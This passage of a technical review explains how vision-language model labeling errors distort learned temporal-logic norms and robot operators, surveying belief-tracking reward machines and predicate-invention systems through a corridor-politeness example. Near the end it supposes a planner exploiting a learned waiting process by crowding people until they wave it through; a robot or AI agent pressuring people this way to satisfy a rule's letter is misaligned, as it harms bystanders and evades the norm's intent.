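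The exact rule also gave 92 percent correct answers from labels that were only 62 percent correct, because a wrong label often doesn't change the answer. For example, if an image has a red circle and a blue circle, the answer is "false" no matter how badly the model labels the squares. When the system had to add two handwritten numbers, however, nearly every misread digit changed the sum, and with seven digits both labels and answers were right 52 percent of the time. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence of correct labels, and how weak depends on the rule.

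Training the VLM to recognize shapes and colors, again on images with only three shapes, raised its recognition on seven-shape images from 62 to 86 percent. Training it on answers did not carry over to busier images. A larger VLM also recognized more. The study used toy images and gave the system its rules, but the result is a reason to use scarce human labels on the propositions instead of on final verdicts.

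Some labels are wrong because the model sees the relevant detail but puts the line between "true" and "false" in the wrong place. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) tested five frontier VLMs on tasks with human-reviewed labels. For changes of physical state, accuracy was 86.1 percent when the prompt contained a decision procedure that put the line in the right place, and 29.4 percent otherwise. Marking the relevant evidence on the image did little by itself, and a procedure that put the line in the wrong place could be worse than none.

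That partly helps anyone who wants to inspect a labeler, because a definition such as "someone is between two people if their feet cross the line joining them" is in the prompt, where a person can read and dispute it. But in the experiment, someone who already knew where the line ran supplied the matching procedures, and finding it automatically remains unsolved.

### One false label in fifty frames

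Suppose a clip lasts 50 frames and everyone in it is polite, so it satisfies G not p. The labeler has a false positive rate of 2 percent on p, and its errors are independent from frame to frame. A single false "true" is enough to make the trace violate the rule. The chance that all 50 labels are correct is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so the clip looks like a violation with probability

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

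The figure is 22 percent with a false positive rate of half a percent, and 98 percent with the original 2 percent rate and clips of 200 frames. Clip length therefore matters as much as labeler quality, and an error rate that looks excellent on a benchmark can make most polite behavior look rude.

Other errors affect other formulas. In the table, w again means "a talker waves the passer-by through", t means "two people are talking", and the labeler's rate of the relevant error is 2 percent.

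| Formula | What happens in the 50 frames | Error that matters | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| G not p | nobody passes between the talkers | false positive on p | 64% |
| G t | two people talk throughout | missed t | 64% |
| F w | nobody waves | false positive on w | 64% |
| F w | one wave lasts three frames | missed w | under 0.001% |

One mislabeled frame can make an "always" formula false. One mislabeled frame can also make an "eventually" formula true, but if the event really happened and lasted a while, the labeler has to miss all of it to make the formula false. "Until" behaves like "always" for its left side, since t U e needs t to hold at every step before e.

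A common fix is to ignore a label unless it persists. If the system counts p as true only after three positive frames in a row, a false violation requires three errors in a row. Such a run can start at 48 places in the clip, each with probability 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, so the chance of a false violation is at most 48 × 0.000008, or under 0.04 percent.

The filter reduces sensitivity. At three frames per second, a person who squeezes through in one second appears between the talkers in three frames. If the labeler catches p in 90 percent of those frames, it catches all three only 73 percent of the time, and about a quarter of the rude clips now pass as polite. More frames per second would help only if the extra frames added new information.

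### Errors that repeat

Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so a VLM that mislabels one will probably mislabel the next in the same way. Some systems copy labels between similar frames to save time, which also copies any errors. Multiplying 0.02 by itself three times ignores this, because it assumes that errors in different frames are independent.

Suppose p means that someone passes between two people who are talking, and the labeler always mistakes "standing close" for "talking". If a third person walks between two strangers waiting silently side by side for the lift, p should be false, but the labeler makes it true in every frame of the crossing. Requiring p to hold for three frames in a row, or ten, does not correct the error.

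The two kinds of error can have the same average rate. Suppose 2 percent of all labels for p are false positives, and compare how each kind affects polite clips of 50 frames.

| Where the 2% of errors fall | Polite clips that look rude | After requiring three frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| independently, over all frames | 64% | under 0.04% |
| on every frame of one clip in 50 | 2% | 2% |

The concentrated errors look much less harmful before filtering, but they are the only ones left afterward. They are also the dangerous ones for a rule learner, because the affected clips share something the learner can pick up. Telling the two rows apart requires knowing where the errors fall, not just the error rate.

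Rephrasing the question runs into the same difficulty. The planner in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) asks the VLM five paraphrases of each question and takes the majority answer. If each answer were independently wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But if the model judges "between" from the flat image, as the three models in *CueClash* tended to, all five paraphrases will probably get the same wrong answer. When the answers agree, the planner also asks whether the current viewpoint shows enough to decide, and if not, the robot moves to look again. A new viewpoint can correct errors that rephrasing cannot, but the same VLM decides whether one is needed.

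The labels of Parac and colleagues contain both scattered and regular errors. In a simple grid world, the VLM was right 99.6 percent of the time and the small network trained on its labels reached 100.0 percent, so training removed the VLM's scattered mistakes. For "the window is fully open", the VLM was right 59.0 percent of the time and the network 58.3 percent, because the mistakes were regular enough for the network to learn them. For the drawer, accuracy rose from 74.6 percent for the VLM to 81.7 percent for the network, so training removed some of the mistakes but not all.

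### What a learner makes of such traces

Suppose there are 100 polite clips and 100 rude ones, each 50 frames long, and each rude clip contains a crossing that lasts three frames. In each frame, the labeler has a 2 percent chance of reporting a crossing that isn't there and a 2 percent chance of missing one that is, with all errors independent. The right rule is G not p, meaning that a crossing never occurs, but with these labels it is false for about 64 of the polite clips.

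A learner that requires a perfect fit must reject the true rule, and will return either a long formula that fits accidents in the traces or nothing. A learner that tolerates some misfits can do better by choosing G not (p and X p), meaning that p never holds at two steps in a row. That formula misjudges about 4 clips, two polite and two rude, instead of 64, so almost any scoring method will rank it higher. It is sensible engineering, because the learner has found the persistence filter by itself, but it misstates the norm. Someone reading it would conclude that a quick dash between two talkers is acceptable, and nothing in the formula shows that the exception comes from the labeler.

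When the only data are recordings of normal behavior, wrong labels can cause a method to miss a true rule entirely. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method prefers formulas that people satisfy much more often than random behavior does. If the labeler falsely detects p in 2 percent of frames, people who always follow the rule G not p ("never p") appear to satisfy it in 36 percent of 50-frame clips and in less than 2 percent of 200-frame clips. In the longer clips, a norm that everyone follows looks like one that almost nobody follows, and a method that also penalizes complexity may well choose a less informative formula.

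Repeated errors are worse, because a wrong rule can fit them perfectly. Suppose the labeler reports p whenever a person carrying a box walks near the talkers, because the box hides the gap between them. Several polite clips contain such a person, and nobody who actually passes between talkers carries a box. Let c mean "someone is carrying a box". Then G (not p or c) fits every clip as labeled. The rule is "never pass between talkers, unless someone is carrying a box", which sounds plausible because people might make that exception for someone with their hands full. But it would let a delivery robot walk between talkers whenever it carried a box.

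In other cases the formula looks right but includes the labeler's repeated mistakes, and a person who checks it will approve it because reading it doesn't reveal them. If the labeler confuses standing close with talking, and the recordings contain no clip of someone passing between two strangers, the learner will find that G not p fits every recording. The robot will then refuse to pass between any two people who stand near each other, because the labeler marks all such cases as p. If the labeler failed to recognize a conversation in sign language, the same formula would let the robot pass between the signers.

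Knowing the error rates helps a learner handle scattered errors. If it knows about the 2 percent error rate, it can calculate that G not p should look violated in about 64 of 100 polite clips, and so not count 64 apparent violations as evidence against the rule. This requires separate false-positive and false-negative rates for each proposition, and it goes wrong when errors cluster. *From Pixels to Predicates* traces some of the failures in its experiments to wrong labels.

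### Following a task with doubtful labels

Parac and colleagues built known error rates into a system that follows a task. The system does not learn its rule, but it handles label errors more carefully than any other system described so far.

The task takes the form of a reward machine. Formally, a reward machine consists of

- a finite set of states U, with a starting state and, optionally, an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure;
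- a set of propositions P;
- a function from U × 2^P to U, which gives the next state from the current state and the set of propositions that hold now;
- a function from U × U to the real numbers, which gives the reward for each move between states.

For a robot with a parcel, the starting state could be "on the way". If e becomes true because the robot has reached the far end, the machine moves to "delivered" and gives a reward of 1. If p becomes true because the robot has passed between two people talking, the machine moves to "failed" and stays there. The state records whether the robot passed between the two people, which the camera image at the far end doesn't show.

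If the system treats every label as correct, one false p puts the machine in "failed" for good. Parac and colleagues therefore keep a belief, a probability for each state, and update it at every step. For each possible move from a state u to a state u′, they add up the probabilities of all the true label sets that would cause the move. They calculate each of these by multiplying the prior, which is how likely the label set is in state u, by the probability that the labeler produces the observed labels if that label set is true. This second factor comes from the labeler's true positive rate, the probability that it returns true when p holds, and its false positive rate, the probability that it returns true when p doesn't hold. The new belief in u′ is the sum of the move probabilities over all states u, weighted by the old belief in each u and then rescaled so that the beliefs add to 1.

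Suppose that p holds in one frame in a thousand, the true positive rate is 90 percent and the false positive rate is 2 percent. The robot is certainly in the state "on the way" when the labeler returns p. A real crossing has probability 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, and a false alarm has probability 0.999 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a belief in "failed" of about 4 percent, where naive tracking would make it 100 percent. The robot's reward is the change in its expected total reward under this belief, so a doubtful label changes the reward only a little.

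The prior can also encode which propositions occur together. In an example by Parac and colleagues, a robot must reach a red object in a grid world where every object has both a color and a shape. If the labeler outputs "red" with no shape, 94 percent of the belief stays on "not there yet". If it outputs "red" and "circle" together, 84 percent of the belief moves to "there". Similarly, the machine for the robot arm encodes that the drawer can't open while locked, so a false "open" on a locked drawer can't count as progress.

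The method was tested on twelve tasks in three simulated environments by training a policy (the robot's way of choosing actions) on the resulting rewards. On all twelve tasks, these policies beat those trained with a VLM that judged the whole task at once. The robot arm had the worst labels, so its results show the most about errors. The figures are success rates.

| Task | Labels taken at face value | Belief without the structural prior | Full belief | Perfect labels |
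|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both, then lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Keeping probabilities without the structural prior was no better than taking labels at face value. The gain came from knowing which combinations and sequences were possible. The full belief matched perfect labels on three of the four tasks. On the closing task, the only one that depends on recognizing a closed drawer and a closed window, it reached 0.53, against 0.97 with perfect labels. Bad labels don't fully explain the gap, because another learning method reached 0.92 on that task with the same VLM labels. However, that method did worse on both tasks with the cube.

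Parac and colleagues also added errors to perfect labels in the grid world by flipping each label with a fixed probability. The first task was to visit six objects in a set order of colors, and the second was to visit three colors in order without touching a triangle. At a 2 percent flip rate, face-value tracking ended up with a wrong state in 46 percent of episodes on the first task and 37 percent on the second. Success was 0.55 and 0.70 with face-value tracking, and 0.79 and 0.85 with the full belief. At 5 percent the gap widened, with success at 0.16 and 0.42 for face-value tracking and 0.52 and 0.79 for the full belief. On the first task, assuming half the true error rate did no harm. Assuming twice the true rate did almost no harm at 2 percent, but at 5 percent the robot learned nothing.

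The labels in that experiment were flipped independently, so it tested the belief update on the kind of error the update assumes. The update treats the labels of different propositions and different frames as independent evidence. If twenty frames show the same closed window and all are wrongly labeled "fully open" for the same reason, the update counts them as twenty observations instead of one. This could explain the weak result on the closing task, although Parac and colleagues did not test for it.

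Their reward machine also comes from a written description of the task, not from observed behavior, so nobody has yet shown with this system that a belief protects rule learning. Experts wrote the propositions, machines and priors used for the policy results. In a separate test, a language model wrote the propositions and machines, and its machine matched the expert's in 114 of 120 runs. A reward machine cannot count without limit, and the method works best when each proposition corresponds to something visually unambiguous.

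The two error rates also have to be estimated. Parac and colleagues did this by comparing the VLM's labels with the true ones on a set of recorded episodes, which is easy in a simulator that stores the true labels. For a real corridor, a person has to watch clips and mark the frames in which somebody passed between two people who were talking.

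## How are new predicates found from demonstrations of behavior?

As in the clip with the wave, a learner sometimes needs a predicate that its vocabulary lacks. In several recent robotics systems, a foundation model looks at recordings and suggests new predicates, and a search then keeps the useful ones. Most of this work concerns robots that stack blocks, make coffee or clean tables. The recordings are sequences of observations and actions, and the learned rules describe the actions.

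### Rules about actions

An operator is a rule about one action. It lists the preconditions, which must hold before the action, and the effects, which are the atoms that the action makes true or false. *From Pixels to Predicates* reports this operator for wiping a table, learned from recordings of a person tidying up:

- Before: the robot is holding an object, the object is an eraser, and nothing lies on the table.
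- After: the table has no marker scribbles on it.

A planner chains operators together. If the eraser is at the bottom of a narrow bin, for example, the planner finds the sequence "dump, pick up, wipe", although nobody demonstrated it with an eraser. Wiping requires holding the eraser, picking it up from the floor requires it to be on the floor, and in another learned operator, dumping out a bin puts its contents on the floor.

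A temporal formula such as G not p is true or false of a whole episode, while an operator predicts whether one step will work and what it will change. A norm can still be written as an operator, for example by giving the action "walk between a and b" the precondition that a and b are not talking.

### From a recording to a short list of predicates

Pix2pred, the system in *From Pixels to Predicates*, starts with a handful of recorded demonstrations. Each consists of images taken before and after every action, the names of the actions, and a short description of each object. The robot can already perform the actions. The experimenters also supply a few predicates for stating goals, but do not specify which others to find or how many.

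The VLM first reads a whole recording in order and proposes ground atoms. It is prompted for atoms that change when an action happens, then for others that matter, and for synonyms and antonyms of each. If it proposes cooked(patty1), it should also propose something like grilled(patty1) and uncooked(patty1). The repetition is deliberate because later steps can only remove predicates, so the method fails if the VLM doesn't propose one that the task requires.

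A program then deletes invalid atoms, such as Inside(apple, room1) when the recording has no object named room1. It generalizes the rest by replacing each object with a variable of the same type, so OnTop(apple, coffee_table) becomes OnTop(m, t) for any movable object m and any table t. In the corridor, Talking(Ana, Bo) would become Talking(a, b). The program drops duplicates, and the VLM labels every remaining atom in every image. During training, the VLM also explains each label and then rechecks its answers.

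The program uses these labels to learn operators. It groups all the steps in which the same action caused the same changes, and each group becomes one operator. The changes are the operator's effects, and the atoms that held before the action in every step of the group are its preconditions. One wrong label can remove a true precondition or create a separate group for a change that never happened. Pix2pred has a threshold to address each problem. In most of the simulated tests, the program counted an atom as a precondition if it held in 80 percent of the group's steps, and deleted any operator that covered less than 5 percent of an action's steps.

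The last step is to choose predicates by hill-climbing. The search starts with none of the candidates, tries adding each one, learns operators with it, and computes a planning score. It keeps the candidate that improves the score most and repeats the process with the others, stopping when the best remaining candidate improves the score by less than a threshold. According to *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the score measures whether a planner using the operators reproduces the demonstrated plans and how much searching it needs to do so.

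The search also tests the labeler to some extent, because a predicate that the VLM labels erratically produces erratic operators and so tends to score badly. For a burger patty, the VLM proposed "clear", "cooked", "cool", "grilling", "raw" and "uncook", and the search kept "cooked", which was relevant to the goal and accurately labeled. This test covers only the training images.

### How well it works

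The tests covered three simulated domains (a stove, a burger kitchen and a coffee machine) and two real ones that used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. For the real tasks, a person photographed their own work from a first-person viewpoint. The test tasks changed the objects, the room, the number of objects or the goal. The baseline was a VLM that received the same demonstrations and planned the actions directly.

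| Real-robot task | Demonstrations | Solved by pix2pred | Solved by VLM planning directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and wipe a table | 6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Run a juicer | 10 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Fifteen trials per task is a small sample, and a trial counted as solved if the system produced a correct plan. Still, the failures of direct planning follow a pattern. It failed all three trials on one of the two new table goals and on both new juicer goals, where the robot had to combine steps from different demonstrations. Pix2pred solved the hardest juicer goal in only one trial of three.

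In simulation, pix2pred did best on four of five sets of tasks. On the fifth, boiling a kettle, the plan has only two steps, and a VLM given the demonstrations did about as well. Operators helped in the burger tasks, where the robot starts about half of the test tasks with something in its hand, which never happened in the demonstrations. The VLM planner tried to pick up the next item anyway, but pix2pred had invented a predicate for an empty hand, so its planner put the first item down.

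The selection step was essential. The VLM usually proposed over 100 predicates, and the program failed entirely when it learned operators from all of them. Letting the VLM choose a short list worked better but was still consistently worse than the search. In the burger kitchen, the VLM chose "cooked" and "chopped", but also "raw", "whole" and "available", which were redundant or inconsistently labeled and led to operators that fitted only the training recordings.

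The rules were good enough, but the VLM's labeling was the method's weak point. Every failure on the real robot, and most failures in simulation, came from a wrong label at test time. In the juicer task, the VLM could not judge whether a cup stood under the correct valve, whatever the predicate was named, so the experimenters marked the two regions on the table by hand. These tests used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models would make fewer mistakes.

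### What a reader can find in the learned operators

The operators are short enough to check by hand, and some have obvious errors. The operator for picking up an object from a table has the effect that nothing is left on the table. This was true in the demonstrations, where the table held one object, but it is false for a table with two. For the juicer, a cup may go under the waste valve only if it is plastic. A glass would work just as well, but the cups in the demonstrations were all plastic. Someone reading the operators can easily delete this condition.

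Names are less reliable. In the three burger tasks, the search needed a predicate for "the robot's hand is empty" and found three different ones:

- empty_hands(robot), which means what it appears to mean;
- a test of whether the sensor value for the robot's fingers is at most 0.5;
- clear(robot), in operators that already contained a different predicate, also named Clear(robot).

A reader can tell what the third predicate, "clear", means from the operators but not from its name. Picking something up makes the predicate false, and putting something down makes it true. So a reader can sometimes work out what a predicate does in the rules even if its name is misleading. But the operators don't show what the VLM looks at when it labels clear(robot).

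### Predicates written as code

An earlier system, *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), has a VLM write each predicate as a short Python function, which can itself query a VLM. The function for "the robot is holding the block" first reads the finger sensor and returns false if the hand is open. If the hand is closed, the function crops the image to the robot and the block and asks the VLM whether the robot is holding the block. A person can see from the code how much of the answer comes from the sensor and how much from the VLM.

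The system has three strategies for proposing predicates:

- Discrimination: the VLM sees states in which an action succeeded and states in which it failed, and writes code that predicts which is which.
- Transition modeling: the VLM sees images from before and after a successful action and describes what changed.
- Unconditional generation: the VLM builds new predicates from existing ones without looking at any recordings.

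The strategies complement one another. Discrimination directly targets preconditions, but the VLMs often failed to spot the relevant difference between two scenes. Describing a change is easier, but it cannot find properties that never change, such as the material of a block. Unconditional generation adds logical combinations that would not come from any single image. In the coffee task, the number of failed plans fell from 800 to zero over eight rounds of learning, by which point the search had selected 9 of 46 candidate predicates.

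Across five simulated domains, the learned predicates did about as well as predicates that experts wrote by hand. But labeling was again the limit, because the VLM proposed suitable predicates that it could not label reliably. In one task some blocks were too heavy to lift, and the VLM proposed "is wood" and "is metal". It could not label them consistently, and switching to black and white blocks didn't help, so the experimenters made the blocks red and green. They also had to supply "the jug is filled" by hand because the VLM could not label it well enough.

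### Learning from failures and from explanations

Recordings of successful behavior can leave unnecessary preconditions undetected. If every recording shows a robot filling one cup, the jug is always full and in the machine before the robot pours. A learner that keeps whatever was always true makes both into preconditions for pouring, so a robot filling three cups puts the jug back into the machine before each one. *VisualPredicator* avoids this by preferring the shortest preconditions that still separate successes from failures. The human recordings used by pix2pred contain no failures, so pix2pred cannot do the same.

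*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) invents predicates by comparing a robot's successful and failed attempts at the same action. The robot starts without any predicates and tries sequences of actions that it expects to include both successes and failures. If the current rules predicted success for two attempts at an action but only one succeeded, the system shows the pair to a foundation model and asks for a predicate that distinguishes them. It does the same when a success and a failure appear to have changed the same things. The system keeps a new predicate only if the predicate helps explain all the attempts so far, which usually eliminates predicates that happen to fit only one pair.

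In a simulated kitchen with GPT-5 as the foundation model, this method compared well with a version that prompted the model for predicates in batches. Yang and colleagues describe that version as their closest adaptation of pix2pred.

| Operators | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Impossible tasks recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| Learned from contrasting pairs | 74% | 40% | 100% |
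| Learned from batches of proposals | 23% | 2% | 63% |

A high score in the last column is easier to get than it looks. A version that explored at random also reached 100 percent there while solving only 4 percent of the easy tasks, because rules that almost never produce a plan will not produce one for an impossible task either.

Yang and colleagues also prove that once the system has resolved all such pairs, its rules correctly predict whether the action succeeded in every observed attempt. The proof does not require correct labels, so a predicate named "the lid is open" could have many wrong labels and still satisfy the theorem, as long as the labels separate the successes from the failures. Their second theorem, which does assume correct labels, shows that the error rate on unseen attempts shrinks.

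A robot that learns by trial and error might drop an egg in a kitchen or walk through somebody's conversation in the corridor. It could instead learn from clips of people being rude, or from being told. In *InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the robot learns from what a person tells it. It announces its next action, and the person either approves it or explains what is wrong, for example that the robot can't pick up a coaster because the coaster is too large to grasp. GPT-4 turns this explanation into a new predicate, "graspable", a new precondition for picking things up, and a label marking the coaster as not graspable. GPT-4 then writes Python code for the predicate and corrects the code until its output agrees with the person's labels.

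After training on simple tasks, the robot solved 73 percent of the hardest new tasks in simulation and 40 percent in the real world. A person supplies the labels and explains the reasons for them, so the system has less to guess. However, the code works from data such as the positions and categories of detected objects. It could test whether an object is small enough to grasp, but it would need a gesture detector to recognize a wave.

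### Training a network to see the new predicate

If the VLM proposes good predicates but labels them badly, one option is to keep the proposals and replace the labeler. Wang and colleagues have a language model propose how each action changes a predicate. For "holding", picking something up would make it true, putting it down would make it false, and wiping would not change it. A small neural network then learns, without hand-labeled images, to produce labels that change in this way. It has to return false before each pick and true after it, and the same value before and after each wipe. If the network cannot satisfy the pattern, the language model receives a low score for its proposal and revises it.

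On average over four simulated domains, the full method solved 94 percent of new tasks, compared with 25 percent when the language model made its proposals only once, without refinement. On photographs of a real table, the method learned from 20 demonstrations and planned correctly for 92 percent of new tasks.

Wang and colleagues also ran pix2pred on these photographs. Their tests distinguish more clearly than the original ones between how well it proposes predicates and how well it labels them. Without specially written prompts, it failed to propose key predicates. When given all the right predicates, it still solved only 33 percent of the new table tasks, because GPT-4o labeled them inconsistently in the cluttered scenes. When also given some of the correct labels, it solved 73 percent. Wang and colleagues caution that this compares complete systems and doesn't isolate the methods of inventing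 predicates. Their own system's remaining failures on a real robot also came mainly from wrong labels, in situations unlike the training data.

The drawback is that the meaning of the symbols is ambiguous. Many properties can follow the pattern "true after picking up, false after putting down". After picking something up, the robot is holding it, but its gripper is also closed and its arm may be raised. If the arm is always raised at that point, a network that detects a raised arm would satisfy the training objective perfectly. This is another reasoning shortcut. The pattern of changes is the only definition that a reader can inspect, whereas a prompted VLM at least comes with a sentence in English, though the VLM may not follow it.

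### Building complex predicates from simple ones

Some predicates are too complicated for a VLM to label directly from an image. *VisualPredicator* handles these with derived predicates, which a program computes from simpler ones. For example, a block is "on a plate" if it lies directly on the plate or on another block that is on the plate. The VLM only labels which objects lie directly on others, and the code follows the stack down to the plate.

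"Nothing is on the table" is another such predicate, and computing it removes the mistake in pix2pred's operator for picking things up. Taking a toy away makes "this toy is on the table" false, but whether the table is then empty depends on the other toys, so no operator can list "nothing is on the table" as a reliable effect. Wang and colleagues therefore let operators change only the basic predicates, and the planner recomputes the derived ones after each step.

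In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) learn predicate definitions from examples, whereas people or language models wrote the definitions in the earlier cases. Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that, together with known facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The task is to build towers from blocks of different materials. The program learns three predicates in order, adding each to the known facts before learning the next.

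1. The first predicate says which material belongs at which level. One learned rule is that a block belongs on level 1 if it is made of stone.
2. The second says what a tower is. A list of blocks is a tower from a given level up if the first block belongs at that level, and the rest of the list is either empty or a tower from the next level up.
3. The third says where towers may stand, relative to a central square.

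The second rule refers to itself, so it covers towers of any height. After learning from towers of two and three blocks, the program could plan towers of four once Borys and Stepanova added the rule that wood belongs on level 4. Learning all three predicates perfectly took 243 positive and negative examples on average, or 77 when they picked the examples by hand.

They recommend this approach for predicates like "the jug is filled", which VLMs label unreliably in one step. Their experiment does not test it on such predicates, because it used synthetic blocks and gave the program correct labels instead of images. People also chose the simple predicates, the three predicates to be learned, and their order. The experiment does show that a learner given a good vocabulary can assemble definitions that people can read and dispute.

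In the corridor, "a waves x through" could be split into "a raises a hand, a faces x, and x is about to pass", and a person can check each part against the video. However, if each label is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 86 percent of the time. Splitting the question helps only if the VLM answers the simple questions much more accurately than the complicated one.

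### "Waved through"

Suppose a system has learned G not p and then receives the clip in which Ana waves Chen through between herself and Bo and the observer marks this as fine.

Following Yang and colleagues, the system would look for a second clip to contrast with the first, in which someone walks between two talkers and the observer marks this as rude. The existing vocabulary can't distinguish the two crossings, so the system shows both clips to a VLM and asks what is true in one and false in the other. The VLM might propose WavesThrough(a, x), but also Hesitates(x) or Smiles(a). The labeler then labels every clip with each candidate, and the search keeps whichever works best.

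Hesitates(x) may fit the clips as well as the wave does, if everyone who received a wave had first stopped and waited. Only a clip of someone who hesitates and then barges through, or a person who reads the rule "you may pass if you hesitate first" and objects, can then rule it out. Polite(x) would be worse because it is an evaluative predicate, meaning that nobody can apply it without already judging whether the behavior was acceptable. The rule "you may pass if you are polite" would separate the clips perfectly and be readable, but it would be useless, and none of the proposers described here has a step that would reject it.

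The wave can also be lost later, in the steps that protect the learner from noise. Suppose the learner has only recordings of acceptable behavior, as in pix2pred, and they show people passing between two others 20 times. In 18 cases the two are silent, and in the other 2 they are talking and one of them has waved. Whether the wave is kept depends on the settings.

| Vocabulary | Setting | What the learned operators allow |
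|---|---|---|
| Without the wave | a precondition must hold in 80% of cases | passing only between silent people |
| Without the wave | a precondition must hold in all cases | passing between anyone |
| With the wave | delete operators covering under 5% of cases | passing between silent people, or after a wave |
| With the wave | delete operators covering under 40% of cases | passing only between silent people |

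In the first row, "silent" holds in 90 percent of the cases, so the learner treats the two waves as errors. In the second row, the same two cases make the learner drop the norm. In the last two rows, the two waved crossings form their own group because the wave is over after the crossing, and this group covers 10 percent of the cases. Pix2pred used the 5 percent limit in simulation and the 40 percent limit on the real robot. Deleting rare patterns is reasonable for juicers, where a rare pattern is probably a wrong label, but exceptions to social norms are rare too. A person who reads the final rules can't see that the learner deleted an exception unless the system also reports what it deleted.

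If the wave survives, operators can also fix a fault in the earlier rule, (G not p) or ((not p) U w), which lets everyone through for the rest of the clip after one wave. The fix is a predicate MayPass(x, a, b), meaning that x currently has permission to pass between a and b.

| Action | Must hold before | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| x passes between a and b | a and b are silent | x is on the other side |
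| a waves x through | a and b are talking | MayPass(x, a, b) becomes true |
| x passes between a and b | MayPass(x, a, b) | x is on the other side, MayPass(x, a, b) becomes false |

The norm is now that, at every step, MayPass(x, a, b) must hold if x is between a and b while they are talking. Each permission covers one person for one crossing. A reader of the table may still disagree with it, for example because Ana gave permission on Bo's behalf, and can add a condition requiring both speakers to agree.

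MayPass is harder to label than the wave because Ana's hand is down by the time Chen is between the two talkers, so no single image shows that he has permission. The system has to remember that permission. It could, for example, carry the value forward from the previous step, as pix2pred does by including the previous labels in the prompt. If the system misses the wave, that error also carries forward, and the whole crossing looks rude.

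The wave is also not one of the robot's actions, so a planner that knows only the robot's operators can never plan to obtain permission. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds processes that run without the robot acting, such as a jug filling under a tap. Each process has a condition that starts it, a condition that must hold throughout, an effect, and a probability distribution over the delay. A language model proposes a few candidate processes for each kind of change in the recordings, and the method uses a statistical score to select among them. In five simulated tabletop environments, robots learned when to wait and when to do something else in the meantime.

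In the corridor example, the learned process might be that if the robot stands close to two people who are talking, one of them waves it through after about five seconds. The planner could then compare waiting with taking a detour. It would also have a way to get permission by crowding people until they give in, which the norm in the table does not forbid. A person who reads the process next to the norm can notice this and add a rule about how close the robot may wait.

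## How are new predicates found from examples sorted into classes?

When a person has sorted the examples into two classes, like the corridor clips marked fine or rude, a new predicate is useful if it helps tell the classes apart. Most of this work uses photographs or short texts instead of robot recordings, so the rules contain no operators over time.

### A small programming language for each task

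*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) starts from 12 or 20 images, half of them positive examples of a hidden rule and half negative. The system looks for the rule in three steps.

1. Propose. A VLM looks at the images and lists objects, properties and actions, usually ten or fewer of each. The prompts ask for things that differ between images and do not mention which images are positive, so the VLM cannot choose words to match the verdicts.
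2. Label. The VLM goes through the images one at a time and describes each using only the listed words. A photograph of a party might become "birthday cake; candles, colorful".
3. Search. The words fill the gaps in a small programming language. It has functions such as "an object of this kind exists" and, for some datasets, counting, along with "and", "or" and "not". A grammar allows only combinations that make sense, and every complete program returns true or false for an image.

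The search has a ten-second limit, during which it runs candidate programs on the stored descriptions and ranks them by the share of examples they sort correctly. In one task, the VLM on its own proposed the rule "contains a candle or candles", which was also true of a negative image. The search found "there is a birthday cake and there are candles".

When two programs sort equally many examples correctly, the one with the higher weight wins. A program's weight is the product of the weights of its parts. The parts of the language itself have uniform weights, and each proposed word e has the weight

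w(e) = (n_pos / N_pos) × (n_pos / (n_pos + n_neg)).

n_pos and n_neg are the number of times the word occurs in positive and negative examples, and N_pos is the number of positive examples. The first factor is high for words that most positive examples share, and the second is high for words that rarely occur in negative ones. A word that never occurs in a positive example gets 0.01.

Suppose the images are twelve photographs of the corridor, and the six that show rude behavior are the positive examples. All six show someone walking between two people who are talking. Two of the negative examples show this too, but in those one of the talkers is waving.

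| Word | Rude photographs | Fine photographs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| walking between | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 |
| talking | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| box | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| waving | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.01 |

"Someone is walking between" sorts ten of the twelve examples correctly. "Someone is walking between and nobody is waving" sorts all twelve, so it ranks first even though "waving" has a tiny weight. But the search also tries high-weight combinations first, so programs that mention waving come late, and in a harder task the ten-second limit might pass before the search reaches them.

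The formula favors words that are common in positive examples, but an exception to a prohibition appears in the negative ones. Counting the fine photographs as positive would help, because "waving" would have a weight of 0.33 and "walking between" 0.08, raising the product of their weights from 0.0075 to 0.028.

Ties are a second weak point. If all six rude photographs happened to include a box, as in the earlier example, "box" would have a weight of 1, and "someone has a box" would easily beat the true rule.

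The formula made little difference in the experiments. It changed a model's average accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.1 points compared with weighting all words equally.

### What the search adds

Wüst and colleagues compared their system with direct prompting, where a VLM is given all the examples, writes a rule in one sentence, and then applies it to new images. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images, so guessing scores 50 percent. The table shows their results averaged over five open models.

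| Dataset | Example of a hidden rule | Direct prompting | Program search | Models that did worse with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-HOI | someone carries a surfboard | 64.3% | 72.9% | none |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | a lighthouse by the sea | 63.0% | 64.2% | 2 of 5 |
| Bongard-RWR | round objects | 50.1% | 53.3% | 1 of 5 |
| COCOLogic | a dog or a car, but not both | 75.0% | 77.5% | 2 of 5 |
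| CLEVR-Hans3 | a small metal cube and a small metal sphere | 48.5% | 75.2% | none |

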